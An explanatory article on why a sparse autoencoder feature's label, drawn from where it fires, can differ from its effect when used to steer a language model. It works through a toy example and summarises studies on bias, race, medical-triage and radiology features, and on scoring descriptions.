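# Why a sparse autoencoder feature can fire on one thing and steer toward another

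## What a sparse autoencoder feature reads, writes and is named after

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. At each point in the text, it rebuilds that activity from a few active features out of a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. The features come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and have another language model write a short description, called a label. They can also turn a feature up while the model runs, which is called steering, and compare the model's output with the label. The two often match, but not always.

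Suppose a feature in some model reaches its highest values only on clinical notes, such as discharge summaries, records of ward rounds and medication charts, and is labeled "clinical notes". An experimenter gives the model the opening line of a story and turns the feature up, expecting medical jargon. The model instead writes about people who depend on others for their care, including patients, a prisoner waiting for a guard to bring his dinner, and a nursing-home resident who can't get out of bed alone. The mechanism that could produce such a feature is ordinary and starts with how an SAE computes features.

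### The residual stream and the two halves of an SAE

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector (a long list of numbers) through its layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and the final version determines the score, or logit, of each possible next token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer, with the model's blocks reading and writing its value.

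Many researchers suspect that a model represents far more concepts in this vector than the vector has dimensions, each as a direction that overlaps a little with the others. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), training three SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt vector accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original, so the features could miss up to 35% of it.

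The computation has two steps. First the encoder gives every feature an activation value. For a residual-stream vector x, feature i gets

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, bᵢ is a number called the bias, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. Then the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small on average:

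‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, and keeps most features at zero most of the time. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, instead set any activation below a learned threshold to zero and penalize the number of active features rather than their total activation. In both versions, wᵢ and dᵢ are separate weights, and no term in the formula rewards them for pointing the same way.

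In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction reads from the residual stream and controls whether the feature is on. When the feature is on, it writes the decoder direction into the stream.

### The clinical-notes feature in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. The first measures how much clinical vocabulary a text contains, and the second measures how much the text is about people in care. The invented feature has an encoder direction of (2, 0), a bias of −4 and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8).

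A clinical note is at (5, 4). Its activation is 2 × 5 + 0 × 4 − 4 = 6, so the feature fires. A prison report is at (1, 4). It concerns people in care as much as the note does, but its sum is 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 − 4 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. Changing the report's second coordinate would not turn the feature on, because the encoder multiplies that coordinate by zero.

On the clinical note, however, the feature's decoder contributes 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), and the larger component is on the care axis.

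To label a feature, researchers run the SAE over a large corpus, rank the passages by activation and keep the top ones (Templeton and colleagues drew their displayed examples from the top 20). For this feature, ranking by activation is the same as ranking by clinical vocabulary, so the list will be full of clinical notes, and the label "clinical notes" will correctly describe when the feature fires. The 0.8 in the decoder doesn't affect the ranking, so the labeller can't infer it from these passages.

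Real labels have further weaknesses. They depend on the corpus. Templeton and colleagues took their text examples from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, and warn that these contain none of the chat-style data on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron's apparent meaning varied with the dataset used to study it. Labels based on top-activating examples can also miss weaker responses. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires most strongly on mentions of the bridge and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, which a reader of only the top 20 examples would miss. Even a perfect description of when a feature fires would not establish what the feature does. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could, in principle,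 respond consistently to something and have no function at all.

### Steering, ablation and the logit lens

To find out what a feature does, someone has to intervene. Templeton and colleagues steer as follows. They split the residual-stream vector into the part that the SAE rebuilds and the error that it misses. They set one feature to a chosen value α, rebuild the vector with that value, add the error back untouched and let the remaining layers run. They do this at every token. Because everything else cancels, the net change to the stream is

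(α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

The encoder direction affects the push only through the feature's current value. On text where the feature is off, that value is zero, so the push is α times the decoder direction. Steering the clinical-notes feature at strength 10 on such a text adds (6, 8). The push is larger on the care axis, which the encoder gives no weight, than on the vocabulary axis, which the feature is named after. In this simplified example, the story about the prisoner is what we should expect.

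"Strength 10" can mean a weak intervention in one paper and a strong one in another, because papers measure strength differently. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the feature's own maximum over the training data and typically try values from −10 to 10. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add a multiple of the maximum feature activation on the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to fixed values between 100 and 575. Templeton and colleagues also found that they usually had to exceed a feature's natural range to get interesting results, and that at around 100 times the maximum the model typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever.

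In ablation, the experimenter instead sets an active feature to zero, which subtracts fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the stream, and looks at what changes. On the clinical note, this removes (3.6, 4.8) and leaves (1.4, −0.8). On the prison report it removes nothing, since the feature was already off. Ablation and steering are therefore hard to compare directly. Ablation can only show a feature's role in texts where it fires, while researchers mostly steer in texts where it doesn't, so the results may differ without either being wrong.

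In a small comparison by Templeton and colleagues, how strongly a feature fired was also a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. They ablated every active feature on two prompts and found a correlation of only 0.12 between activation and effect. On the prompt that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Two prompts are very little evidence, and the researchers call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked, but the results are still a reason for some caution about ranking features by activation.

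The logit lens is a check that takes less compute because it doesn't require running the model. It applies the model's final normalisation to the feature's decoder direction and multiplies the result by the output matrix, which holds one direction per token in the vocabulary. This gives a list of the tokens that the feature would promote if its contribution went straight to the output. For a two-dimensional example without the normalisation, suppose the token "diagnosis" has output direction (1, 0) and "inmate" has (0, 1). The clinical-notes feature raises the logit of "diagnosis" by 0.6 and that of "inmate" by 0.8 per unit of activation, so the logit lens would have shown the mismatch before anyone steered with the feature.

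For real features, the method works well when the top tokens it lists form a coherent cluster. Liu and Deng ablated each such feature on the prompt that activated it most and measured the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with roughly 0.1 or less for features of similar size without a coherent cluster. Only about a quarter of features in the two Gemma 2 models had such a cluster, and this share rose to roughly 50% or fell to roughly 10% when Liu and Deng loosened or tightened their thresholds. Many of the features they examined act on the next layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and a list of output tokens does not include this effect.

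Liu and Deng also ran the matching projection on the encoder side, comparing each encoder direction with the model's input tokens. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, many features in early layers line up with a recognisable group of input tokens, but almost none line up with a group of output tokens. The input-side matches nearly disappear after the first third of the model, and by the final layer over half of the features line up with output tokens.

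### Why training lets firing and writing diverge

An SAE could rebuild the clinical note at (5, 4) exactly with two features, one writing (1, 0) for vocabulary and one writing (0, 1) for care. The activity penalty given above is then 5 + 4 = 9. A single feature whose decoder points at (5, 4) also rebuilds the note exactly, with a penalty of √41, or about 6.4. If clinical vocabulary nearly always appears together with people in care, one feature that writes both has the lower penalty, so training tends towards it.

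The encoder, by contrast, has to produce a high value on the note at (5, 4) and zero on the prison report at (1, 4), which another feature already covers. The second coordinate is 4 in both texts, so only the first distinguishes them. The encoder therefore learns what separates clinical notes from everything else, while the decoder learns what clinical notes contain, including what they share with prison reports.

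One can make the decoder half of this exact. Hold the activations fixed, and let r be whatever the rest of the dictionary leaves unexplained. Ignoring the activity charge, the decoder direction that minimises the squared error is

dᵢ = E[fᵢ r] / E[fᵢ²]

where E is the average over the training data. In words, it is the average leftover, weighted by how strongly the feature fired. A decoder of (0.6, 0.8) would suit notes whose leftover has, on average, three parts vocabulary to four parts care. The note at (5, 4) is heavier on jargon than that, which is why ablation left a remainder.

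Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive the same asymmetry from the theory of sparse coding. For a given set of active features, the best reconstruction leaves an error at right angles to every active decoder direction. This condition ties the decoder to the activations but does not constrain the encoder. They then trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open model, some with the encoder and decoder sharing weights and some with separate weights. With separate weights, features that often fired strongly together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder of one barely responded to what the other wrote. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the theory assumes that the set of active features stays fixed, and Costa and Tolooshams state that their measure has no bearing on meaning or on the model's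 behaviour.

Sparsity affects the encoder in another way. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), encoder weights act as gates and must be nearly orthogonal to typical activations, or the feature would always be on. An encoder direction therefore depends partly on what the feature must not fire on.

The same issue arises outside SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call the encoder "detective" and the decoder "generative", and cite Haufe and colleagues (2014), who showed that the weights of a good detector may reflect more than the signal of interest. A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives an example. Suppose one measurement equals the signal minus some noise, and another is that same noise. Adding them recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal detector gives both a weight of 1,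 even though the second measurement is unrelated to the signal. The clinical-notes feature has the opposite problem, because its detector gives zero weight to an axis that carries most of the pattern.

The usual measure of how far apart the two directions are is the cosine between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For the invented feature it is 0.6. Liu and Deng report a mean of about 0.8 across most layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, dropping to around 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 for an SAE trained on embeddings, and finds that the cosine tends to be lower for features with close neighbours in the dictionary. This fits the explanation above, because such features have more near misses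 to avoid.

Even with a cosine of 0.8, a decoder direction of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the encoder. We can't tell from the geometry alone what that component means. It might be the prisoner and the nursing home, or more of what any reader would file under "clinical notes".

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can fire on the same inputs in fixed proportion and still write in directions at right angles to each other, even when the SAE reconstructs perfectly. A labeller who works from examples would give both features the same name, but steering them would push the model in unrelated directions. Two features can also have identical decoder directions and never fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues treat the effect on the output as a separate comparison, because the layers above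 the SAE can turn two different written directions into the same change in the logits. Their result doesn't show how often these cases occur.

### Label error, polysemanticity and a concept wider than the examples

When an experimenter steers "clinical notes" and gets prisoners, there are three explanations that are easy to run together.

One is label error, in the strict sense that the description is wrong even about when the feature fires. The feature may respond to any abbreviated record that staff write at the end of a shift, and the corpus happened to contain many from hospitals. It would then fire on a warehouse log but not on a doctor's letter written in full sentences. Checking the feature on a fresh sample of text can reveal this error without any steering.

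Another is polysemanticity, where the feature carries two or more unrelated meanings. Arad and colleagues use the word for single neurons that entangle unrelated concepts. SAEs were supposed to solve this problem, but their features can have it too. The clinical-notes feature would be polysemantic if it stood for both medical records and imprisonment, with no connection between them. Its label would then correctly describe only one of the two meanings.

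The feature may instead stand for a single concept that is broader than the examples show. Here that could be something like "people who depend on others' care", with clinical notes happening to produce the highest activations. The label would then describe the examples accurately but be too narrow for the concept. Templeton and colleagues examined a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, which fits the label "typos in code". But the feature also fired on bugs in other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, and it did not fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, so that label would have been wrong.

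The two-dimensional feature fits awkwardly in this last group because only its decoder is broad. It stays off on the prison report, so testing it on more text would not reveal the missing cases, whereas the researchers saw the code-error feature's breadth as soon as they tried more inputs.

Whether a feature has several unrelated meanings or one wide concept also depends on what counts as related. A person may see a link between a hospital ward and a prison wing that the model doesn't use, or miss one that it does. Tests that separate the two explanations therefore have to show how the model groups things. For example, they could check whether steering also makes the model mention dependent people who appeared in neither the label nor the first outputs, such as children in foster care.

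A feature can be polysemantic, represent a wide concept and have a wrong label all at once. Label error is a fault in the description, while the other two are properties of the feature. For example, a feature might represent dependence on care in general, also fire on railway timetables for some unrelated reason, and have a label that is wrong about both.

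## Cases where firing and steering came apart

The clinical-notes feature is made up, but researchers have had similarly unexpected results when steering with real features. In some cases, steering changed the output on more topics than the feature's label covers. In another, it introduced a stereotype along with the labeled concept. In others, it had little or no effect on what the label describes.

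### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early statement of the problem. A few months earlier, the company had shown that turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, and its researchers now wanted measurements instead of striking examples. They took 29 features from the largest of the three SAEs on the model's middle layer. Most concern subjects such as gender roles, ageism, racism, abortion and political neutrality, but a few concern less related ones, such as refusals and Asian food (Durmus and colleagues, 2024, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*).

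Before testing for bias, the researchers looked for steering strengths at which the model still worked. They varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and tested the model's general academic knowledge with MMLU and its knowledge of biomedical research with PubMedQA. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that, and the range was much the same for all 29 features. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot", but it is safe only in the sense that the model still does fairly well on these tests. If the factor has the same meaning as in the work of Templeton and colleagues, to which Anthropic refers for the details, a factor of 5 is five times the highest value that the feature reached in the training data, so the range extends far beyond the values that a feature takes without steering.

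Within that range, they ran two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was BBQ, a standard test of nine kinds of social bias, and the other measured the model's position on abortion and immigration.

The "gender bias awareness" feature fires on discussions of gender bias. Increasing its steering factor from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age bias.

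Anthropic suggests that gender bias rose with the "awareness" feature because the steered model focuses so much on gender that its answers are scored as biased. The feature labels are also automated descriptions of topic, which don't indicate which way steering will push the model. A feature that fires on texts about discrimination could make the model more discriminatory, less so, or neither.

An example in the appendix makes the first suggestion plausible. When asked to complete a sentence that begins "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model gave some versions with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it wrote only "she", then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession and that there are also many male nurses. At 12, its output was a ramble about women in elementary teaching. The answer at 5 is about gender bias, so the label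 describes it reasonably well, but a test that counts stereotyped answers would still give the model a worse score. The example doesn't explain the change in the age score.

The mismatch was starker on the political questions. Moving the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature that was supposed to be about immigration raised the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points.

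The immigration feature is hard to compare with the anti-abortion feature because it may represent a topic rather than a stance. Durmus and colleagues describe it as firing on the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which people bring up to refute as well as to endorse. Opposition to abortion, by contrast, is a stance. Amplifying a topic need not shift the model's answers in either direction.

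Anthropic suggests that the 21.6 points may arise because the concepts behind the features are correlated, and the appendix contains some evidence for this from a test without steering. The researchers told the model what to think about abortion, then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when the prompt said that it generally opposed abortion, and 16% when the prompt said that it generally supported abortion rights. That 35-point gap is larger than the one from steering, even though the prompts don't mention immigration. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore seems to associate the two positions, so an anti-abortion feature that wrote nothing about immigration could still shift the immigration answers, because later layers would add the associated position. However, a prompt in *strong* support of abortion rights produced 41% anti-immigration answers, which a simple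 left-right association would not predict.

These numbers are also noisy. The researchers estimated each percentage from 10 sampled answers per question, and they say the noise is visible in their plots, especially around a factor of zero. For a question on which the model is evenly split, 10 samples give a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Averaging over 100 such questions would reduce this to about 1.6 points, or 2.2 for the difference between two strengths. An effect of 3.9 points would then be hard to tell from no effect, while one of 21.6 points would be much larger than the noise.

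Steering with the political-neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic reads this as neutrality, but a model that picked answers at random would also end up at 50%. The knowledge tests make random answering less likely within the safe range, but they don't rule it out for questions of opinion. The steering also applied to the whole prompt, including the question, so it may have changed how the model understood the question as well as how it answered.

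Some features did roughly what their labels suggest. Turning the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature up to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age score by 17%. Its effects were also broad, but that would not count as a mismatch, because balance is a broad idea. Whether an effect is off-target depends on how much the label covers.

Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for the contexts in which a feature fires to match its effect on the output. The study covered 29 features out of millions, all chosen for their subject, so we can't use it to estimate how often the two differ. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report a mismatch for features labeled as AI disclaimers. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) treats side effects as normal and tries to predict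 them before steering from properties of the feature, such as the geometry of its decoder.

### A race feature in Gemma 2

Steering with the anti-abortion feature changed answers on a subject where the feature doesn't appear to fire. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature whose steering effect is easier to predict from the contexts where it fires, if one reads the examples as well as the label.

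Researchers wanted to know whether language models use a patient's race when they shouldn't. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two of Google's models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, and recorded the highest activation of each SAE feature on each summary. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, had about 16,000 features each, and were applied at layer 12 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one. The researchers then used a simple classifier to find the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so explicit mentions alone wouldn't have helped the classifier much.

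In both models, the most predictive feature fires strongly on "Black" and "African American". It also fires on preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients, and on incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use.

The labels leave out most of this. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels from each feature's ten strongest examples in the clinical text, because the public labels suited medicine badly. The new label for the smaller model's feature was still only "Term 'African-American' ethnicity", and the one for the larger model's feature added "and medical conditions". Someone who steered with either feature based on its label would have had no reason to expect prisons or guns.

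The steering test used 500 summaries of hospital stays, each with a prompt to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and give reasons. Turning the feature up raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 in the 9B model. In one example, the unsteered model replied that the note didn't mention race and that nothing in it suggested belligerence. The steered model called the patient African American, answered "yes", and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Neither model gave race as a reason in any of its steered explanations.

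Features for white patients had almost no such effect, changing the share of "yes" answers by −1 and +9 points. They are an imperfect control because they come from later layers, 19 and 31. Ahsan and Wallace had to use those layers because the candidates they found in the middle layers also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell".

Ahsan and Wallace's steering strengths can't be compared directly with Anthropic's much larger ones. They added 0.03 times the highest activation of any feature on the input in the 2B model, and 0.06 times in the 9B model. The strongest feature on an input may be far more active than the race feature ever is. They chose these values on 100 separate summaries, scoring each strength by the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how garbled the text was. That rule favours strengths that produce more "yes" answers, so the 51 and 80 points show what the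 feature can do under favourable conditions. The formula they give also replaces the residual-stream vector with the SAE's reconstruction. Unlike Templeton and colleagues' method, it doesn't add back the error, so part of the change could come from what the SAE failed to rebuild.

This feature may combine two separate meanings, one for Black identity and one for violence and the law. Steering would then add both, and the predicted risk of belligerence should rise even if the prompt described the patient as white. Or the feature may reflect a single association that the model learned from its training data, in which mentions of Black people appear unusually often near words about prisons, shootings and drugs. In that case, the model's representation of a Black patient includes the stereotype, or leads to it in later layers, and there is no separate meaning to remove.

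The pregnancy conditions fit the learned association better. They have nothing to do with violence, and their correlation with race links them to the other examples. Ahsan and Wallace also found a feature with a similar mix of examples in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and an accidental pairing of unrelated meanings is less likely to appear in several models. However, they selected these features because the features predicted race in hospital records. A feature that combined the words "African American" with anything else more common in Black patients' notes would have been more likely to be selected, even if the combination were an accident of SAE training.

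The belligerence test is also inconclusive. The model had to write down the patient's race before answering, so the "yes" may have followed from the words "African American" in its output rather than from anything else in the feature. Those words can't explain every additional "yes" in the 9B model, where the share of "yes" answers rose by 80 points while only 78% of outputs described the patient as Black, but the difference accounts for only a few answers. Adding the race to the note in words, without steering, and asking about belligerence would test this directly. Ahsan and Wallace made this edit for other questions, such as whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, and it shifted the answers significantly, but they don't report it for belligerence.

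The effect of ablation depended on the task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the 2B model to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. But on realistic tasks, where the model had to assess a patient from notes or a case description, removing every race-related feature they had found (seven in one model and nine in the other) changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits by less than 3%. They suspect that in longer clinical texts, information about race is spread over many features and mixed with medical concepts. Their evidence comes mainly from one model family and one hospital's records.

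### Hazard features that corrected nothing

Steering can also have no effect. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features could fix a model's mistakes in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The test used 400 short cases, some written by a physician and others taken from real patient messages. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, recognised 65 of the hazards and missed 79.

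A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell hazardous cases from harmless ones much better than the model's answers did, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So Basu and colleagues trained an SAE at layer 14, the middle of the model, and found 3,695 features whose activity differed significantly between the two groups of cases. They took the 20 features most associated with hazards and held each at its average value across the cases the model had got right, then at twice that value.

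Steering corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 hits at either strength. With 79 cases, this result is compatible with a true correction rate of up to 4.6%, which would be far too low for a useful tool.

Basu and colleagues think later layers compensate for the change, because the same information may be present in many places and can bypass any one of them. They could be right, but simpler explanations are possible.

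The steering may have been too weak. Its strength depends on the difference between the chosen value and the feature's current one. The researchers chose these features because they separate hazards from harmless cases, and the missed cases were also hazards, so the features were probably already active in many of them. Setting the features to their average value in the successful cases may therefore have changed very little. Even twice that average may fall short of a feature's maximum, which Templeton and colleagues usually had to exceed.

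The SAE is another weak point. No ready-made one was available for this model, so Basu and colleagues trained their own on the 400 cases. These provided 62,662 tokens for 16,384 features, or fewer than four tokens per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in Anthropic's much larger SAEs. An SAE this dense, trained on so little text, may not have isolated any real "hazard features". The researchers acknowledge that SAEs trained on larger datasets might do better.

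The random controls add to the doubt. Steering with random features also changed none of the 144 hazard cases. But in another experiment, Basu and colleagues added a random direction to the same model at layer 23, which corrected 7 misses and disrupted 7 hits. If a random direction can change 14 cases, an intervention that changes none has hardly disturbed the model. One would want to rule out a fault in the set-up before concluding that the later layers repaired the damage.

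Other methods had some success. At layer 23, Basu and colleagues added the average difference between the model's activity on hits and on misses, at a strength of 10. This corrected 19 misses and disrupted 4 hits. The result shows that changing the model's activity at a single layer can correct some of these errors, at least later in the model. It doesn't show that SAE features in general are the wrong tool, because this intervention was better aimed, using the difference between success and failure rather than between hazards and harmless cases.

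The counting method was also crude. A program searched each response for phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care", and a case counted as corrected only if one appeared. With a refined list, the unsteered model was scored as recognising 73% of hazards instead of 45%, so many of the supposed misses were responses whose wording the first list didn't cover.

### Radiology features in MAIRA-2

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of steering results that fall between success and no effect. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 15 of 32 in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports.

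Bouzid and colleagues also measured how good each label was. A language model wrote the label from examples, then tried to predict from the label alone whether the feature would fire on new examples. Only 288 features scored above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. For steering, they deliberately looked for the best case. They used 67 features, choosing 50 for scores above 0.85 and 17 because they fired often, since early trials suggested that such features steer well.

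They added the decoder direction, multiplied by 10, at every token. They chose 10 after trying values from 1 to 100, because it was large enough to cause noticeable changes without pushing the model too far from its usual behaviour. They then compared steered and unsteered reports for 7,906 X-ray studies, using a language model to judge separately how much the labeled concept changed and how much everything else did.

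Steering made no observable difference in about 35% of cases. When it did make a difference, it usually changed other things, whether or not it also changed the intended concept. The cleanest feature, which stands for clear lungs with no signs of disease, changed the labeled concept and nothing else in just 11.3% of reports.

For three features, steering changed more than half of the reports in unrelated ways but had little effect on the labeled concept. One, labeled "Mention of scoliosis in radiological comparisons", had a label score of 0.90. In a report on a normal chest, turning it up added calcified lymph nodes, "known sarcoidosis" (a disease that often affects the lungs) and surgical wires in the breastbone, but no scoliosis. Another fired on notes saying that a doctor had reported a finding by telephone. Turning it up added a collapsed lung and fluid around the other one, but no mention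 of a call.

These labels predicted quite well where the features would fire, so a wrong label in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation here. The labels may still not fit weaker activations, because Bouzid and colleagues scored them only on the strongest fifth of activations and on text where the feature was off. But a mismatch between these labels and the steering results is still better evidence of a gap between firing and steering than a mismatch with an untested label.

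Some of the side effects have a medical explanation. Steering towards fluid around the lungs could also add atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that often occurs alongside such fluid. Bouzid and colleagues say that most of the unrelated changes weren't of this kind. Many arose when the original report was vague, for example "no significant interval change", and the steered report was detailed, because the judge counted the added detail as a large change. If a report already described fluid on both sides, it had little room to show more, so some of the apparent failures to steer may not be failures. Without a comparison against random directions of the same length, it is hard to tell how much of the disturbance is specific to the feature and how much would come from steering equally far in any direction.

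The researchers also discovered that they had accidentally reversed the group sizes in their Matryoshka SAE, a type of SAE that learns several nested dictionaries of increasing size at once. They expect this mistake to have little effect on steering, because label quality and steering success weren't strongly related across features.

Features that worked when Bouzid and colleagues turned them up also tended to work when turned down, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 67 features. This suggests that some features are reliably easier to steer with than others, although a judge that scored certain labels too high in both directions would produce the same pattern. Among the features with the best labels, those that fired more often in the training data steered somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.40. Bouzid and colleagues suggest the model has learned the more frequent concepts better,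 but they didn't test this.

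## Measuring the gap across many features

To learn how often firing and steering differ, researchers have to take the same measurements on a random sample of features rather than rely on hand-picked cases like these. Two groups did this in 2025, one by comparing lists of tokens and the other by testing written descriptions.

### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues compare the top 20 tokens on a feature's logit-lens list, here called L, both with the tokens the feature fires on and with the tokens the model favours under steering.

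The input score covers firing. For each feature, Arad and colleagues collect between 20 and 100 passages on which it fires strongly. The passages come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores activations and labels for SAE features. From each passage they take the single token with the highest activation. If T stands for these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in L:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ L}| / |T|

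Suppose the invented clinical-notes feature has 40 such passages. Its activation peaks on "diagnosis" in 18 of them, on "discharge" in 12 and on "mg" in 10. Its list L contains "inmate", "patient", "caregiver" and "diagnosis", but neither "discharge" nor "mg". The input score is then 18/40, or 0.45. (The formula treats T as a set, which would count each distinct token once and give 1/3. But one of the published scores is 0.822, and no fraction with 20 or fewer distinct matches rounds to that, so repeats must count.)

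The output score covers steering. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer with the feature at a factor of 10. They find the token in L that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and combine its rank r with its probability p, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

The rank term barely changes the score. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, it lowers the score of a token at rank 100 by only 0.04%, and a token at that rank can't have a probability above 1%. The output score is therefore close to the probability of one word. A score of 0.8 means that strong steering makes the model about 80% likely to follow "In my experience," with a word from the list, even if that word makes no sense there. The score measures how directly a feature acts on particular words, which is related to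 how well it steers but isn't the same.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total, using the 16,000-feature SAEs from Gemma Scope. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores drop to near zero and output scores rise. Both scores are low in the layers between. Few features score high on both.

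A feature from layer 8 of the 2B model has "primary", in various spellings, at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues used it to steer a story that begins "She saw a", a high strength made the model repeat the word "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to signal the current word to later layers, which then predict the next one. So the mismatch here arises in the rest of the model rather than in the SAE, whose feature both detects and writes "primary".

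At medium strength, the same story became one about a teacher "responsible for teaching her son". Arad and colleagues mark this as no steering effect. It's only one sentence, but I would hesitate to say there was no effect, because a teacher is related to primary school. A score based on 20 specific tokens can't detect that connection.

A feature from layer 22 shows the opposite pattern. "Hair" tops its list, and its output score is 0.81, but its input score is 0. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength makes the model write that the woman in the story sees "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At a higher strength, the model writes only "hair". An input score of 0 means that the feature never peaked on a word from its list. It may still peak on words that often come just before "hair", such as "blonde", because a feature this late in the model has to act before the word appears. A person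 would then see little conflict between what the feature fires on and what it steers toward, so a low input score doesn't establish a mismatch in meaning.

Both scores depend on logit-lens tokens, and some concepts aren't expressed by any particular words. A feature for sarcasm, or for people who depend on others' care, could have a consistent effect on the output and still score low on both. This may explain part of the dip in the middle layers. It also makes the scores less informative about the earlier cases, because the social-bias, race and radiology features all came from near the middle of their models.

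### Testing descriptions from both sides

A written description can cover concepts that a list of 20 tokens misses. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) test whether a description predicts when a feature fires and, separately, whether it predicts what steering with the feature does.

For the firing test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The test takes the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average of these values is higher, by any amount, for the first five. The chance of passing by luck is less than even, because a feature that doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences produces a tie, which counts as a failure.

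For the steering test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues have the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature held at each of four values, which gives 12 short texts. They do the same with two other features chosen at random. A second language model then receives the first feature's description and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that fits the description best. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

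They choose the four values so that steering changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, which makes the comparison between features fairer than using a fixed multiple of the activation would. But two of the values are negative, so half of the texts come from steering the model away from what the feature promotes, which probably makes the judge's task harder.

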